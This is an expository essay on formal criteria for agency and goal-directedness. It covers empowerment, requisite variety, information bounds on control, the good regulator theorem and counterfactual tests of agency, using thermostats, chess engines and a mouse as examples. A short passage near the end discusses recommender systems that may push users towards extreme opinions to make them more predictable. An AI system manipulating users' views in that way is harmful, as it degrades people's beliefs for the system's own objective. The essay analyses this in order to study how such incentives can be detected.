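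*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when each action leads to one definite state, the formula for empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of *N* such states has log₂ *N* bits of empowerment, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) states, and an agent whose actions change nothing has zero.

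Salge and colleagues stress that the probabilities have to come from interventions on the action, and the table of four days shows why. In those records, the amount of heating gives no information about the room's temperature, so the calculation would return 0 bits. If an agent is free to choose 10 or 2 degrees of heating without knowing the weather, a result of 19 or 21 °C is ambiguous, because it can come from strong heating on a cold day or weak heating on a mild one. This happens half the time, so the capacity is half a bit. If the agent knows the weather, every result reveals which setting it chose, and the capacity is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues cite a general result that knowing the circumstances can raise average empowerment but never lower it.

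A heater switch with two positions can supply at most 1 bit per step, and less if noise sometimes hides its effect. The bits don't necessarily add up over time. A day of hourly settings has 2²⁴ possible sequences, which would supply 24 bits if each led to a different final temperature. If the final temperature depends only on how many hours the heater was on, there are 25 possible results, or about 4.6 bits.

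In a chess position with 32 legal moves, the engine has at most 5 bits of control over the next position, because each move leads to a different one. If exactly one move wins and the others lose, the engine has only 1 bit of control over the result of the game, and if every move wins it has none. All 32 moves have the same effect on an outcome off the board, such as the temperature of the room, if we ignore the heat from the computer. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* calls this a single-output channel, which has a capacity of 0 bits.

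*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a "sensor" in its formula for empowerment to specify which parts of the future state count. Klyubin and colleagues count only what the agent can perceive. On their version, moving a thermostat's thermometer into an unheated corridor would reduce the thermostat's empowerment to zero, even though the heater could still warm the room.

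Empowerment excludes the rock, because the rock has only one available action and log₂ 1 is 0. It also ranks the engine above the thermostat, as long as the outcome is the chess position. But it doesn't measure how well the engine plays, since a program that always chose the worst legal move would have the same 5 bits. Klyubin and colleagues describe the calculation as removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that is left, its body. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version in which later actions may depend on what has happened so far, but it too uses the maximising policy only to score the situation, not to predict behaviour.

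A thermostat and a person have the same empowerment over the temperature if they work the same switch and read the same thermometer. The person has more empowerment overall because they can also put on a jumper, open a window or leave the house, whether or not they deliberate first. Someone who deliberates carefully in a locked, empty room has very little empowerment.

A system doesn't always aim for high empowerment. Salge and colleagues warn that an algorithm built to maximise empowerment won't seek a goal that leaves few options open. Checkmate is such a goal, because it ends the game. The chess engine has no more moves, so its empowerment over the board falls to zero when it succeeds.

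### Freedom, influence and adaptation

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, offer an account that helps to identify what these measures leave out. They describe three features of a goal-directed agent, using the example of a Mr Jones who waters his lawn:

- Freedom means that the agent has more than one option. Mr Jones can turn on his sprinkler or leave it off.
- Influence means that the choice has consequences. The sprinkler affects how green the grass becomes.
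- Adaptation means that the agent acts because of those consequences. Mr Jones turns on the sprinkler because it makes the grass green, and he probably wouldn't if the grass didn't need water.

The intervention effect measures only influence, so the rock can have the highest score despite lacking both freedom and adaptation. MacDermott and colleagues list channel capacity as another possible measure of influence, but it also depends on freedom, because the number of options sets an upper limit on it. An agent reaches that limit only if each option has a distinguishable result. A capacity of zero can therefore mean that the agent has no options, or that its options make no difference to the chosen outcome. MacDermott and colleagues note that if the sprinkler broke, Mr Jones would have no agency in a model of watering and grass, though he might still be free to walk around his garden. Similarly,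 the engine scores zero for the temperature of the room because its choice of moves doesn't affect it.

Comparing systems by their freedom, meaning the range of actions open to them, gives some support to the intuitive order. MacDermott and colleagues observe that a thermostat can choose only the heater's output, whereas most people can choose from a wide range of physical and verbal actions. They rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. They don't give AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, a single place in this order, because it has far fewer options than a human but pursues its goal more coherently.

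They consider adaptation the most important of the three, but neither the intervention effect nor empowerment measures it. Suppose Mr Jones goes away and leaves a timer that runs the sprinkler on exactly the days he would have chosen. The grass is just as green, and the tap still has the same two settings. But if someone replaced the lawn with plastic grass, Mr Jones would stop watering and the timer would carry on. Detecting this difference requires intervening on what the water does to the grass, then checking whether the watering changes.

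## Feedback and the correction of disturbances

The timer that Mr Jones left behind runs his sprinkler on fixed days, whatever happens to the grass. Engineers call this open-loop control. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, compare it to a throttle or a hand brake, which acts the same way whatever the controlled system does. They divide control into three steps: sensors estimate the state of the system, a strategy turns the estimate into a decision, and actuators carry it out. An open-loop controller omits the first step. A closed-loop, or feedback, controller includes it, so the effects of one action show up in the readings that determine the next.

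In this loop, the thermostat repeatedly compares the reading with its two thresholds and switches the heater if necessary, which changes the next reading. If someone opens a window, the heater stays on for longer, although the thermostat can't detect windows. With a timer that added the same heat every day, the room's temperature would vary as much as the weather. The rock in the pipe has no such loop, so it doesn't return if a surge of water dislodges it.

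A thermostat does nothing about cold weather until the room has begun to cool. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, call this error-controlled regulation and consider it primitive, because the regulator can't act until some error has occurred. In their example of better regulation, a centre in a cow's brain increases heat production when the blood cools, but only as a reserve. If ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cause of the coming fall in blood temperature, so the temperature rises without falling first. Acting before the error occurs doesn't require deliberation, however. A person who reads a frost forecast and turns the heater on in advance responds to the cause, but so does a heating system with an outdoor thermometer.

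### The law of requisite variety

Sensing a disturbance does not help a controller that has too few ways to respond. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby made this precise as the law of requisite variety. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) presents the law as a game between a source of disturbances, D, and a regulator, R. D picks a row of a table, R sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. In the version quoted in *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety* (Awbrey, 2020), R wins if the outcome is the letter *a*.

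The same game works for a heated room. Here each cell shows how far the room ends up from 20 °C, and the heater has only two settings:

| Disturbance | Add 0 degrees | Add 1 degree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees too cold | −3 | −2 |
| 2 degrees too cold | −2 | −1 |
| 1 degree too cold | −1 | 0 |
| None | 0 | +1 |

By adding a degree in the first and third rows only, the regulator limits the results to −2 and 0. It cannot do better than two outcomes. *Ashby Ch 11*, a summary of the relevant chapter, explains why by counting. No column contains the same outcome twice, so the regulator has to change columns to get the same outcome in another row, and it soon runs out of columns. With *r* rows and *c* columns, there must be at least *r*/*c* outcomes. In logarithms,

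*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

where *V*, the variety, is the logarithm of the number of different possibilities. The table has 2 bits of disturbance and 1 bit of response, which leaves at least 1 bit of outcome. A heater with four settings, from 0 to 3 degrees, could bring the room to 20 °C every time.

The thermostat introduced at the start faces 16 kinds of weather and can add any whole number of degrees from 0 to 12. Since 16/13 is more than 1, it must allow at least two final temperatures, and it actually allows four, from 20 to 23 °C. Another policy would achieve the minimum of two by heating the room to 23 °C on the 13 kinds of day when that is possible and to 20 °C on the other three. That policy would be a poor one for anyone who wanted 20 °C, but the law applies only to the number of different outcomes, regardless of which ones anybody wants.

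Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term, *K*, for buffering, which reduces variety by a constant amount without any active response, as insulation does for a house. The rock has only one response, so it has zero variety, just as it had zero empowerment. Any steadiness it gives to the flow of water is therefore buffering. This distinguishes the rock in a principled way from the thermostat, which responds differently to different disturbances.

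Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and argues that treating it as an empirical truth ignores many contrary cases and may lead designers to overlook good controllers. The counting argument does assume that no column contains the same outcome twice. But opening every window on a windy day brings a room to the outdoor temperature, however warm or cold it was before, so one response cancels any number of disturbances. Whether the law applies to a particular controller therefore depends on how its actuators work.

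### How much a sensor can contribute

Ashby (1958), in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, relates the law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on how much noise a correction channel can remove. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety*, another entry on the same site, gives one reading of it as a limit on appropriate selection, set by the information available. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a limit of this kind for entropy:

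Δ*H* ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*; *C*)

- Δ*H* is the reduction in entropy that the controller achieves, from the initial state *X* to the final state.
- Δ*H*(open) is the greatest reduction that any open-loop controller could achieve with the same actions.
- *I*(*X*; *C*) is the mutual information between the initial state and the controller's action *C*. It equals *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *C*), the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state.

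Suppose a room is equally likely to be at 19 or 21 °C, and the controller must either add a degree or subtract one. The initial entropy is 1 bit. The results for five controllers, in bits, are:

| Controller | Information | Entropy afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sensor wrong 10% of the time | 0.531 | 0.569 | 0.431 |
| Always adds a degree | 0 | 1 | 0 |
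| Tosses a coin | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Perfect sensor, wired backwards | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a perfect sensor, the room always ends up at 20 °C. A controller that always adds a degree leaves it at 20 or 22 °C with equal probability, so the uncertainty is no smaller than before. Choosing the action by coin toss is worse, because the room may end up at 18, 20 or 22 °C. Touchette and Lloyd prove that, in general, a random mixture of open-loop actions never reduces entropy more than the best single action. A fixed shift never reduces entropy, so Δ*H*(open) is zero here and the whole reduction has to come from the sensor.

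With the faulty sensor, the room ends up at 20 °C in 90% of cases, at 18 °C in 5% and at 22 °C in 5%, which is an entropy of 0.569 bits. The reduction of 0.431 bits is 0.1 bits below the limit of 0.531. The limit holds because, once the controller has chosen its action, *H*(*X* | *C*) bits of uncertainty about the initial state remain on average. The action affects the remaining possibilities as an open-loop action would, so it can remove at most Δ*H*(open) more. Someone who doesn't know which action the controller chose can't be less uncertain about the result than someone who does. In the example, a person who knows that the controller added a degree expects 20 °C with a 90% chance and 22 °C otherwise, which is 0.469 bits. A person who doesn't know the action must also allow for 18 °C, which adds the 0.1 bits by which the reduction falls short of the limit.

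This loss does not occur in Touchette and Lloyd's own example, where the state is 0 or 1 and the controller either leaves it alone or flips it. With the same faulty sensor, only one wrong result would be possible, so the reduction would be exactly 0.531 bits.

For the thermostat with 16 kinds of weather, the amount of heating carries 3.5 bits of information about the weather. It identifies the weather exactly unless the heating is zero, which leaves four possible temperatures. The thermostat reduces the entropy of the room from 4 bits to 0.99, so it uses about 3.01 of the 3.5 bits available. A fixed amount of heating would not have reduced the entropy.

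An observer can therefore use the bound to infer sensing from results. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to the theorem, compares earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs reduce noise without any information about the sound. The headphones detect the incoming wave and produce its inverse, which gives them high mutual information with the source and lets them reduce noise by more than their padding alone could. The rock is like an earplug, in that it may reduce the entropy of the flow to zero but has no information about the water.

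The inference doesn't work in reverse, because a controller can sense the room perfectly and still always make it worse, as the last row of the table shows. Some controllers can detect such a reversal and correct for it, but an ordinary thermostat can't. In a similar case from the guide, a player has to match a five-bit string to reduce entropy, and sees the string but enters the opposite of every bit. Bits also don't all reduce entropy by the same amount. In that game, the best strategy leaves 4.94 bits of entropy for a player who sees nothing, 4.85 for one who sees the first bit, and none for one who sees all five.

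A more awkward limitation is that Δ*H*(open) may be so large that the bound implies nothing. If the heater also had a setting that drove the room to 35 °C in any weather, an open-loop controller could remove all the uncertainty, so a thermostat's steady 20 °C would not prove that it senses anything. *Goal directed optimisation requires information* (2026) illustrates this with someone who needs to go out when there is a 50% chance of rain, and who can take an umbrella, leave it behind, or stay at home. Staying at home makes the outcome entirely predictable, so Δ*H*(open) is very large even though the person accomplishes nothing. The essay replaces entropy with the distance between the actual distribution of outcomes and a chosen goal distribution. If the goal is to go out suitably equipped, staying at home fails, and a person who always succeeds must have at least 1 bit of information about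 the weather. This measure requires the observer to specify the goal first.

In chess, the disturbance is the opponent's reply. If there are 32 equally likely replies, each with a different best answer, an engine that always finds the best answer has 5 bits of mutual information between the position and its move. A list of moves written before the game has none. However, a table that stored the best answer to every reply would have the same 5 bits as an engine that calculated it. A person may have fewer bits than either the thermostat or the chess engine. If they leave the heater off because they are going out, their decision may carry no information about the temperature.

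### Systems that return to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, the AI researcher Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any configuration in a broad set, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. The system includes both the controller and the thing it controls. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program still arrives at the same answer. A satellite is not an optimising system, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and it does not tend to return to the old one.

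For the thermostat, the system consists of the room, the heater, its fuel and the device on the wall. The target set contains the configurations in which the room is between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, and the basin includes every colder room that the heater can warm to that range. The basin excludes a room that the weather keeps at 23 °C and one in which someone has cut the wire to the heater.

Flint doesn't count a bottle cap as an optimising system. A cap keeps water inside a bottle, but water that has escaped doesn't go back in, so the target set is no smaller than the basin of attraction. The same is true of a rock already lodged in the pipe. A rock still rolling down the bank is a harder case, because Flint accepts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as a weak optimising system. The rock fails only because it would have missed the pipe if it had started a metre to the left. If the bank were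 shaped like a funnel, the rock would block the pipe from almost any starting point and would qualify.

An attractor is a state or set of states that a system settles into. Even very simple systems have them, such as an unheated room that cools to the outdoor temperature. *Defining optimization* calls this the problem of "attractors as boring optimization". Flint responds that optimisation comes in degrees. A barrier can stop a ball from rolling to the bottom of a valley, but a robot trying to get the ball there can lift it over the barrier, so the system with the robot recovers from more kinds of disturbance.

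Flint also asks how easily one can retarget a system, which means giving it a different target set through a microscopic change that leaves it equally robust. Altering a few memory registers would make the robot move its ball somewhere else. No such change would make a ball rolling on its own settle in a different part of the valley. A tree is in between, because growing leaves of another shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells at once.

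A thermostat is easy to retarget by turning its dial, and tampering with the sensor also works. If the dial is set to 20 °C but the thermometer reads two degrees low, the thermostat will keep the room at 22 °C. Doubling the heater's power instead warms the room sooner, but the room still settles at about 20 °C. This difference helps locate the goal, which the intervention effect could not do because removing the heater, the thermostat or the wire has the same effect of 0.75. Only changes at or before the comparison with the set temperature alter where the room settles, which suggests that the goal belongs to that part of the causal chain.

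Flint doubts that one can always single out a part in this way. A person who is trying to make money needs a working liver, but Flint thinks that asking whether the liver is the optimiser is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Singling out a part is easier with a thermostat because its designers put the setting and the source of heat in separate components.

A chess engine, the board and an opponent it can beat together form an optimising system, whose target set contains the positions in which the engine has won. If someone removes one of the engine's pawns during the game, it calculates from the new position and may still win. But one wrong bit in its code may stop it altogether. Reversing the sign of its evaluation function, which scores positions, would make it play to lose. A programmer could also make it protect its queen above all else or play for a draw.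 The engine therefore has a much wider range of possible targets than the thermostat, whose dial only selects a temperature. This supports the intuitive order, although Flint gives no formula for measuring that range.

A changing target is not enough to show deliberation. A person heating a room may change their target temperature without anyone else resetting it, for instance when they learn that fuel has become expensive, but a programmable thermostat also lowers its own target at night.

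### The good regulator theorem

A system that returns to its target so reliably might seem to need some knowledge of its surroundings. Conant and Ashby claimed to prove that it does. They asked whether a regulator must include a model or whether its designer can leave one out, and they concluded that the brain, as a regulator for its owner's survival, must model its environment.

In their set-up, the system's state *S* and the regulator's response *R* together determine an outcome *Z*. A regulator is optimal if no other gives *Z* a lower entropy. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the state, *R* = *h*(*S*).

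The proof first shows that an optimal regulator never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state. Suppose that, in a room at 19 °C, a regulator sometimes adds a degree and sometimes subtracts one, so the room ends up at 20 or 18 °C. Always choosing the response that leads to the more probable of these outcomes would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy. An optimal regulator may still mix responses that lead to the same outcome, such as two switches that turn on the same heater, but this variation achieves nothing, so the simplest optimal regulator has only one response to each state.

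In the good regulator theorem, a "model" is a function from the system's states to the regulator's responses. For a room at 19 or 21 °C, the function specifies adding a degree at 19 and subtracting one at 21. A thermostat can satisfy this definition without representing walls, weather or the way heat moves. John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that even a regulator that copies its input would count as a model. He adds that the proof assumes the regulator observes the state perfectly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. A constant function also satisfies the definition. If a rock stops a stream's flow whatever the water does, the outcome has zero entropy and the rock counts as a model of the stream because it has one response to every state.

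Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other regulators may be equally successful without being models, although they are unnecessarily complex, but the paper's title omits this qualification. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the definition of a model is far too permissive for the theorem to support the claim that agents need one. *A straightforward explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* also criticises the original paper as misleading and unclear about what it proves, but considers the result simple and worth knowing.

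Wentworth's repair adds conditions under which a regulator has to store a model. The regulator receives information in two stages and acts only after the second. To save storage, it keeps as little of the first information as it can. The later information determines which of many tasks it faces. If, for every two different states of knowledge, at least one task calls for different actions, the regulator has to retain everything relevant to the system. Wentworth proves that what it stores is then equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each state of the system given the first information.

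A thermostat meets none of the conditions that would require it to remember much. It has one task and needs to remember only whether the heater is on. By contrast, a person may hear the forecast in the morning and learn only in the afternoon whether they will be at home, entertaining guests or away for a week. That person has a reason to remember the forecast in some detail. Later theorems about agents that succeed at many tasks develop a related idea.

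Wentworth's results assume that the regulator maximises expected utility, and he was unsure whether his treatment of imperfect knowledge would also apply to minimising entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version for that case.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) redefines what it means to have a model. Under its definition, a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment. The theorem then covers every good regulator, including those that are needlessly complex or sense only part of their environment, provided the system is deterministic and changes in discrete steps.

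The observer first chooses a good set, which contains the acceptable combinations of regulator state and environment state, such as those in which a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. The regulator is good if the good set contains a regulating set, a non-empty set of combinations that the system never leaves once inside. When the regulator is in a given internal state, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the regulating set.

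A simplified thermostat shows how this works. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one degree with it off. The thermostat switches the heater off when it reads 21 °C and on when it reads 19 °C. Once the cycle has started, the system passes through four combinations:

1. on at 19 °C
2. on at 20 °C
3. off at 21 °C
4. off at 20 °C, after which it returns to the first

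These four form a regulating set. When the thermostat's state is "on", the observer attributes to it the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and when it is "off", the belief that the room is at 20 or 21 °C.

The beliefs also have to change as a reasoner's would. Someone who believes that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, turns on the heater and then reads 21 °C should conclude that it is at 21 °C. The thermostat switches to "off", which stands for the less precise belief that the room is at 20 or 21 °C. Virgo and colleagues allow a reasoner to forget in this way, as long as the new belief doesn't rule out anything that the evidence leaves open. They prove that the beliefs update consistently if and only if the system can't leave the regulating set. A good regulator can therefore always be interpreted as believing that its goal is satisfied and acting so that it remains satisfied.

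This criterion still covers things like the rock. Virgo and colleagues discuss a doorstop, which has one internal state and so one unchanging belief, that the world is somewhere in the regulating set. They call such a model trivial and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues eliminate suspects. The simplified thermostat is slightly more interesting than the doorstop because it has two beliefs and moves between them in response to its readings. Virgo and colleagues think much work remains on how to grade the cases in between.

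They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. The theorem guarantees only that an interpretation exists. Before making one, the observer has to choose the boundary of the system, the good set and the regulating set, and other choices may give the same device different beliefs. The beliefs also do not show how a system arrives at its actions. An observer could attribute the same knowledge of the board to a chess engine that searches for its reply and to a program that looks up the same reply in a table.

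## Whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects

A program that looks up its chess moves in a table can make the same moves as an engine that calculates them. If the rules changed, the table would still give the old moves, while an engine that calculated with the new rules might play differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Counterfactual sensitivity is the degree to which a system's policy would change in this way.

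The definition is meant to state precisely what it means to act for a reason. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it fails the test despite having the highest possible intervention effect. The observer doesn't have to decide beforehand what goal the rock might have.

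### The mouse on the ice

The main example in Kenton and colleagues is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Its decision to go left or right, *D*, affects its new position, *X*, which affects whether it gets some cheese. The utility, *U*, is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse has probability *p* = 0.75 of reaching the side it chose and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

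A mouse that goes right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it goes left, the probability is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. Changing *p* or *q* can reverse the better choice:

| Moves as intended, *p* | Cheese on the right, *q* | Success going right | Success going left | Better choice |
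|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A wind-up toy that always rolled right would behave exactly like the mouse under the original conditions and reach the cheese just as often. They differ only in the second and third rows, where the mouse goes left once it has learned about the change, while the toy still rolls right.

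### Changing the mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues represent such changes by adding a mechanism variable to the structural causal model for each ordinary, or "object-level", variable. The mechanism variable specifies how the object-level variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of *X* is the iciness, *p*, and the mechanism of *U* is the distribution of the cheese, *q*. The mechanism of *D* is the mouse's policy.

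At the object level, the arrows of cause and effect run from the mouse's decision to its position and from its position to the cheese. Between the mechanisms, they run the other way, from the iciness and the cheese distribution to the mouse's policy, because the mouse responds to what it has learned about the ice and the cheese.

Causal models usually assume that mechanisms don't respond to one another. For example, the law relating air temperature to altitude is the same in flat and mountainous countries. An agent's policy breaks this assumption, and Kenton and colleagues warn that methods that depend on it may not suit data about people or about machines that are still learning.

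The timing of an intervention also matters. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism before the system settles on its policy, and in a way the system can find out about. A post-policy intervention comes afterwards, so the system can't take it into account. Suppose an experimenter puts the mouse in the squares many times. Moving the cheese to the left in most trials, from the beginning, is a pre-policy intervention, and the mouse learns to go left. Moving it once, after the mouse has learned to go right, is post-policy. The mouse will still go right, as the toy would, so the result is no evidence against its agency.

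### From experiments to agents

The mouse responds to the iciness only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate what an agent values for its own sake from what is merely useful to it by marking some of the arrows between mechanisms as terminal. An arrow from the mechanism of *W* to the mechanism of *V* is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- The mechanism of *V* still responds when the experimenter has cut *W* off from everything that *W* affects. This shows that *W* matters for its own sake.
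- The mechanism of *V* stops responding when the experimenter has cut *V* off from everything that *V* affects. This shows that the response was for the sake of its consequences.

The arrow from the cheese distribution to the mouse's policy is terminal, because getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model and so there are no downstream effects to cut. If the mouse's choice had no effect on its position, it would have no reason to respond to where the cheese was. The arrow from the iciness to the policy isn't terminal, because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position didn't affect whether it got the cheese.

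The full procedure has four steps:

1. Fix every variable but two by intervention, including the mechanisms. Vary one of the two and see whether the other responds. If it does so under any setting of the fixed variables, draw an arrow. Repeat this for every pair, in both directions.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, make the cuts described above to find out whether it is terminal.
3. Label a variable a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of it.
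4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

In the mouse example, the procedure labels *D* a decision, *U* a utility and *X* neither. The model, with one mouse and three squares, has six variables, counting the mechanisms, and therefore 30 ordered pairs. If each variable had only two values, the four variables outside each pair could take 16 combinations of values, so the first step might need 480 comparisons.

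Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

1. If one links each decision to the utilities that it affects for its agent, every separate cluster belongs to exactly one agent and contains at least one decision and one utility.
2. Whatever the experimenter changes, every agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility in every situation.
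3. An agent that finds several policies equally good always picks among them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The second assumption is hard to satisfy, since few people and no chess engine always find the best action. The proof relies heavily on the fourth, which rules out anything that adapts for the sake of a consequence without being a decision. This comes close to assuming that the definition is correct. Under milder conditions, the procedure still finds every decision whose agent responds to the available interventions, but it may also mislabel other things as decisions.

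Kenton and colleagues think the first assumption is the most likely to exclude interesting cases. If a person and a robot have the same utility, the procedure counts them as one agent. It can also miss someone whose choice affects their own utility only by influencing another person's decision.

### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on below 19.5 °C, which makes a cold room colder on 12 of the 16 kinds of day. The room is at 20 °C on only one of the 16, the same as without a thermostat. The best available policy for the rewired heater would leave it off in a cold room and turn it on in a warm one, and would achieve 20 °C on four. The thermostat's shortfall from that policy, called its regret, is 3/16, or about 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues mention regret as one way to measure how effectively a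 system adapts.

Unlike a thermostat, a person who learned that the heater now cools the room would leave it off and put on a jumper. Kenton and colleagues point out that the test is especially easy to apply to humans, because an experimenter can tell them what has changed.

For a fair test, the experimenter has to change the heater in a way that makes a different rule better. If the heater lost half its power, the thermostat would follow the same rule and leave the heater on for longer. A sensible person might do the same, because the rule would still be a good one.

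The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This gives a reason to distinguish a bottle cap from the rock, because the manufacturer would make wider caps if bottles had wider necks, but nobody made the rock to fit the pipe.

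In the online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems, and may find it highly counterintuitive to treat a system combined with its creation process as an agent. Testing the combination also reveals little about the thermostat, because its designers would pass the test without it.

### Turning the dial

Turning the dial changes what the thermostat does, whereas reversing the heater does not. An observer might treat the dial as the mechanism that determines which temperatures are good, and would then find an arrow from it to the switching rule.

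A thermostat responds to its dial even when the response has no effect. Suppose an electrician disconnects the heater, so that the thermostat can't affect the temperature. At 17 °C, it still switches its output on if the dial is at 20 °C and off if the dial is at 15 °C. A person who knew that the heater was disconnected would have no reason to use the switch differently for the two targets. McCarthy's definition of deliberate action seemed to need a second condition, and one candidate is that a response should disappear when it would no longer have consequences.

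MacDermott and colleagues treat robustness and ease of retargeting as separate qualities. They measure robustness by the changes in the environment to which an agent adapts appropriately, and ease of retargeting by the changes in utility to which it adapts. The thermostat is easy to retarget within the range of its dial, but it isn't robust to a reversal of its heater.

### Three ways to change the rules of chess

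If a new rule removed any piece that makes a capture, along with the piece it captures, taking a pawn with the queen would lose the queen. Whether a chess program adapts depends on how it works and how the change reaches it.

A programmer could write the rule into the engine's move generator, the code that lists the legal moves and works out the position after each one. The engine's next search would then show that taking the pawn loses the queen, and the engine would usually choose another move. The programmer would have changed only the description of what a capture does, and the engine would calculate which captures to avoid. Rewiring a thermostat for a heater that now cools the room would change its policy directly, because a thermostat can store that fact only in its switching rule. The engine's adaptation may still be incomplete, because its evaluation function reflects the value of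 pieces in ordinary chess.

If the rule changed without anyone updating the program, the engine would take the pawn and lose its queen. Given the new position, it would play on sensibly, so it would correct for the disturbance, but it would keep making the same mistake in later games, even the hundredth. A person who hadn't heard about the change might also lose a queen, so one such loss is no evidence against either player. But the person would notice the change well before the hundredth game.

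A neural network can learn chess by playing millions of games against itself, then select each move directly from the position without calculating ahead. If its developers have frozen it so that it no longer learns, the new rule doesn't change its choices, and it has no move generator into which anyone could write the rule. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. On their definition, the frozen policy generally isn't an agent, but the training process is, because training under different rules would produce a different policy.

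Such a training process can contain more than one agent. In an actor-critic method, one program, the critic, estimates the reward that each action will bring, and another, the actor, uses those estimates to choose actions. The actor adapts only when the critic's estimates change, so it doesn't respond if the effects of its actions change while the critic stays fixed. Kenton and colleagues' procedure labels both as agents, with the accuracy of the estimates as the critic's utility and the estimated reward as the actor's. Treating the critic as the only agent would wrongly suggest that the combined system isn't trying to influence the reward.

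The engine and the frozen network could play identical games under ordinary rules, and they would then have the same optimisation power and intervention effect. Kenton and colleagues make a related criticism of definitions based on how well a goal compresses a description of behaviour, namely that these definitions consider only what a system actually does.

### Effects that the system is trying to produce

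The test also helps to separate the effects an agent aims at from those it produces incidentally. Suppose a person's heater hums and keeps a neighbour awake. If the person would use a silent heater in the same way, the neighbour's lost sleep is incidental. If they would lose interest in the heater once it stopped humming, they were probably using it to keep the neighbour awake.

Kenton and colleagues apply this reasoning to systems that recommend online content, which may push users towards extreme opinions because such users are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was meant to remove the incentive to change opinions by rewarding a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. But developers commonly fit such models to records of past clicks. If people's opinions responded differently to what they saw, the records would differ, and so would the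 predictions and the policy that the system learned. By this test, the system is still influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, although the result can change depending on how the user model is built.

### Machines that discover a reversal

Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, discussed reversals like that of the heater long before anyone stated the definition in terms of mechanisms. A student using a compound microscope has to push the slide farther to the right to centre an object that appears to the right of the centre. Students are clumsy at first but learn the co-ordination within a few days. Similarly, when an engine-driver moves to the other side of the cab, the elbow movement that used to close the throttle now opens it. Ashby took such cases to show that no inborn mechanism with fixed properties could account for learned behaviour, and he set out to explain how a machine could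 adapt in the same way.

Ashby's own machine, the homeostat, was an attempt to do this. Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* describes four units, each with a suspended magnet and a needle that currents from the units can deflect. Strix Research, in notes on the book, counts 32 settings that control the direction and strength of these currents. The units and their currents form an ordinary feedback loop. A second loop monitors certain essential variables. Whenever one of them goes outside its limits, this loop changes the settings at random until it finds some that keep the variables within their limits. Ashby called this ultrastability.

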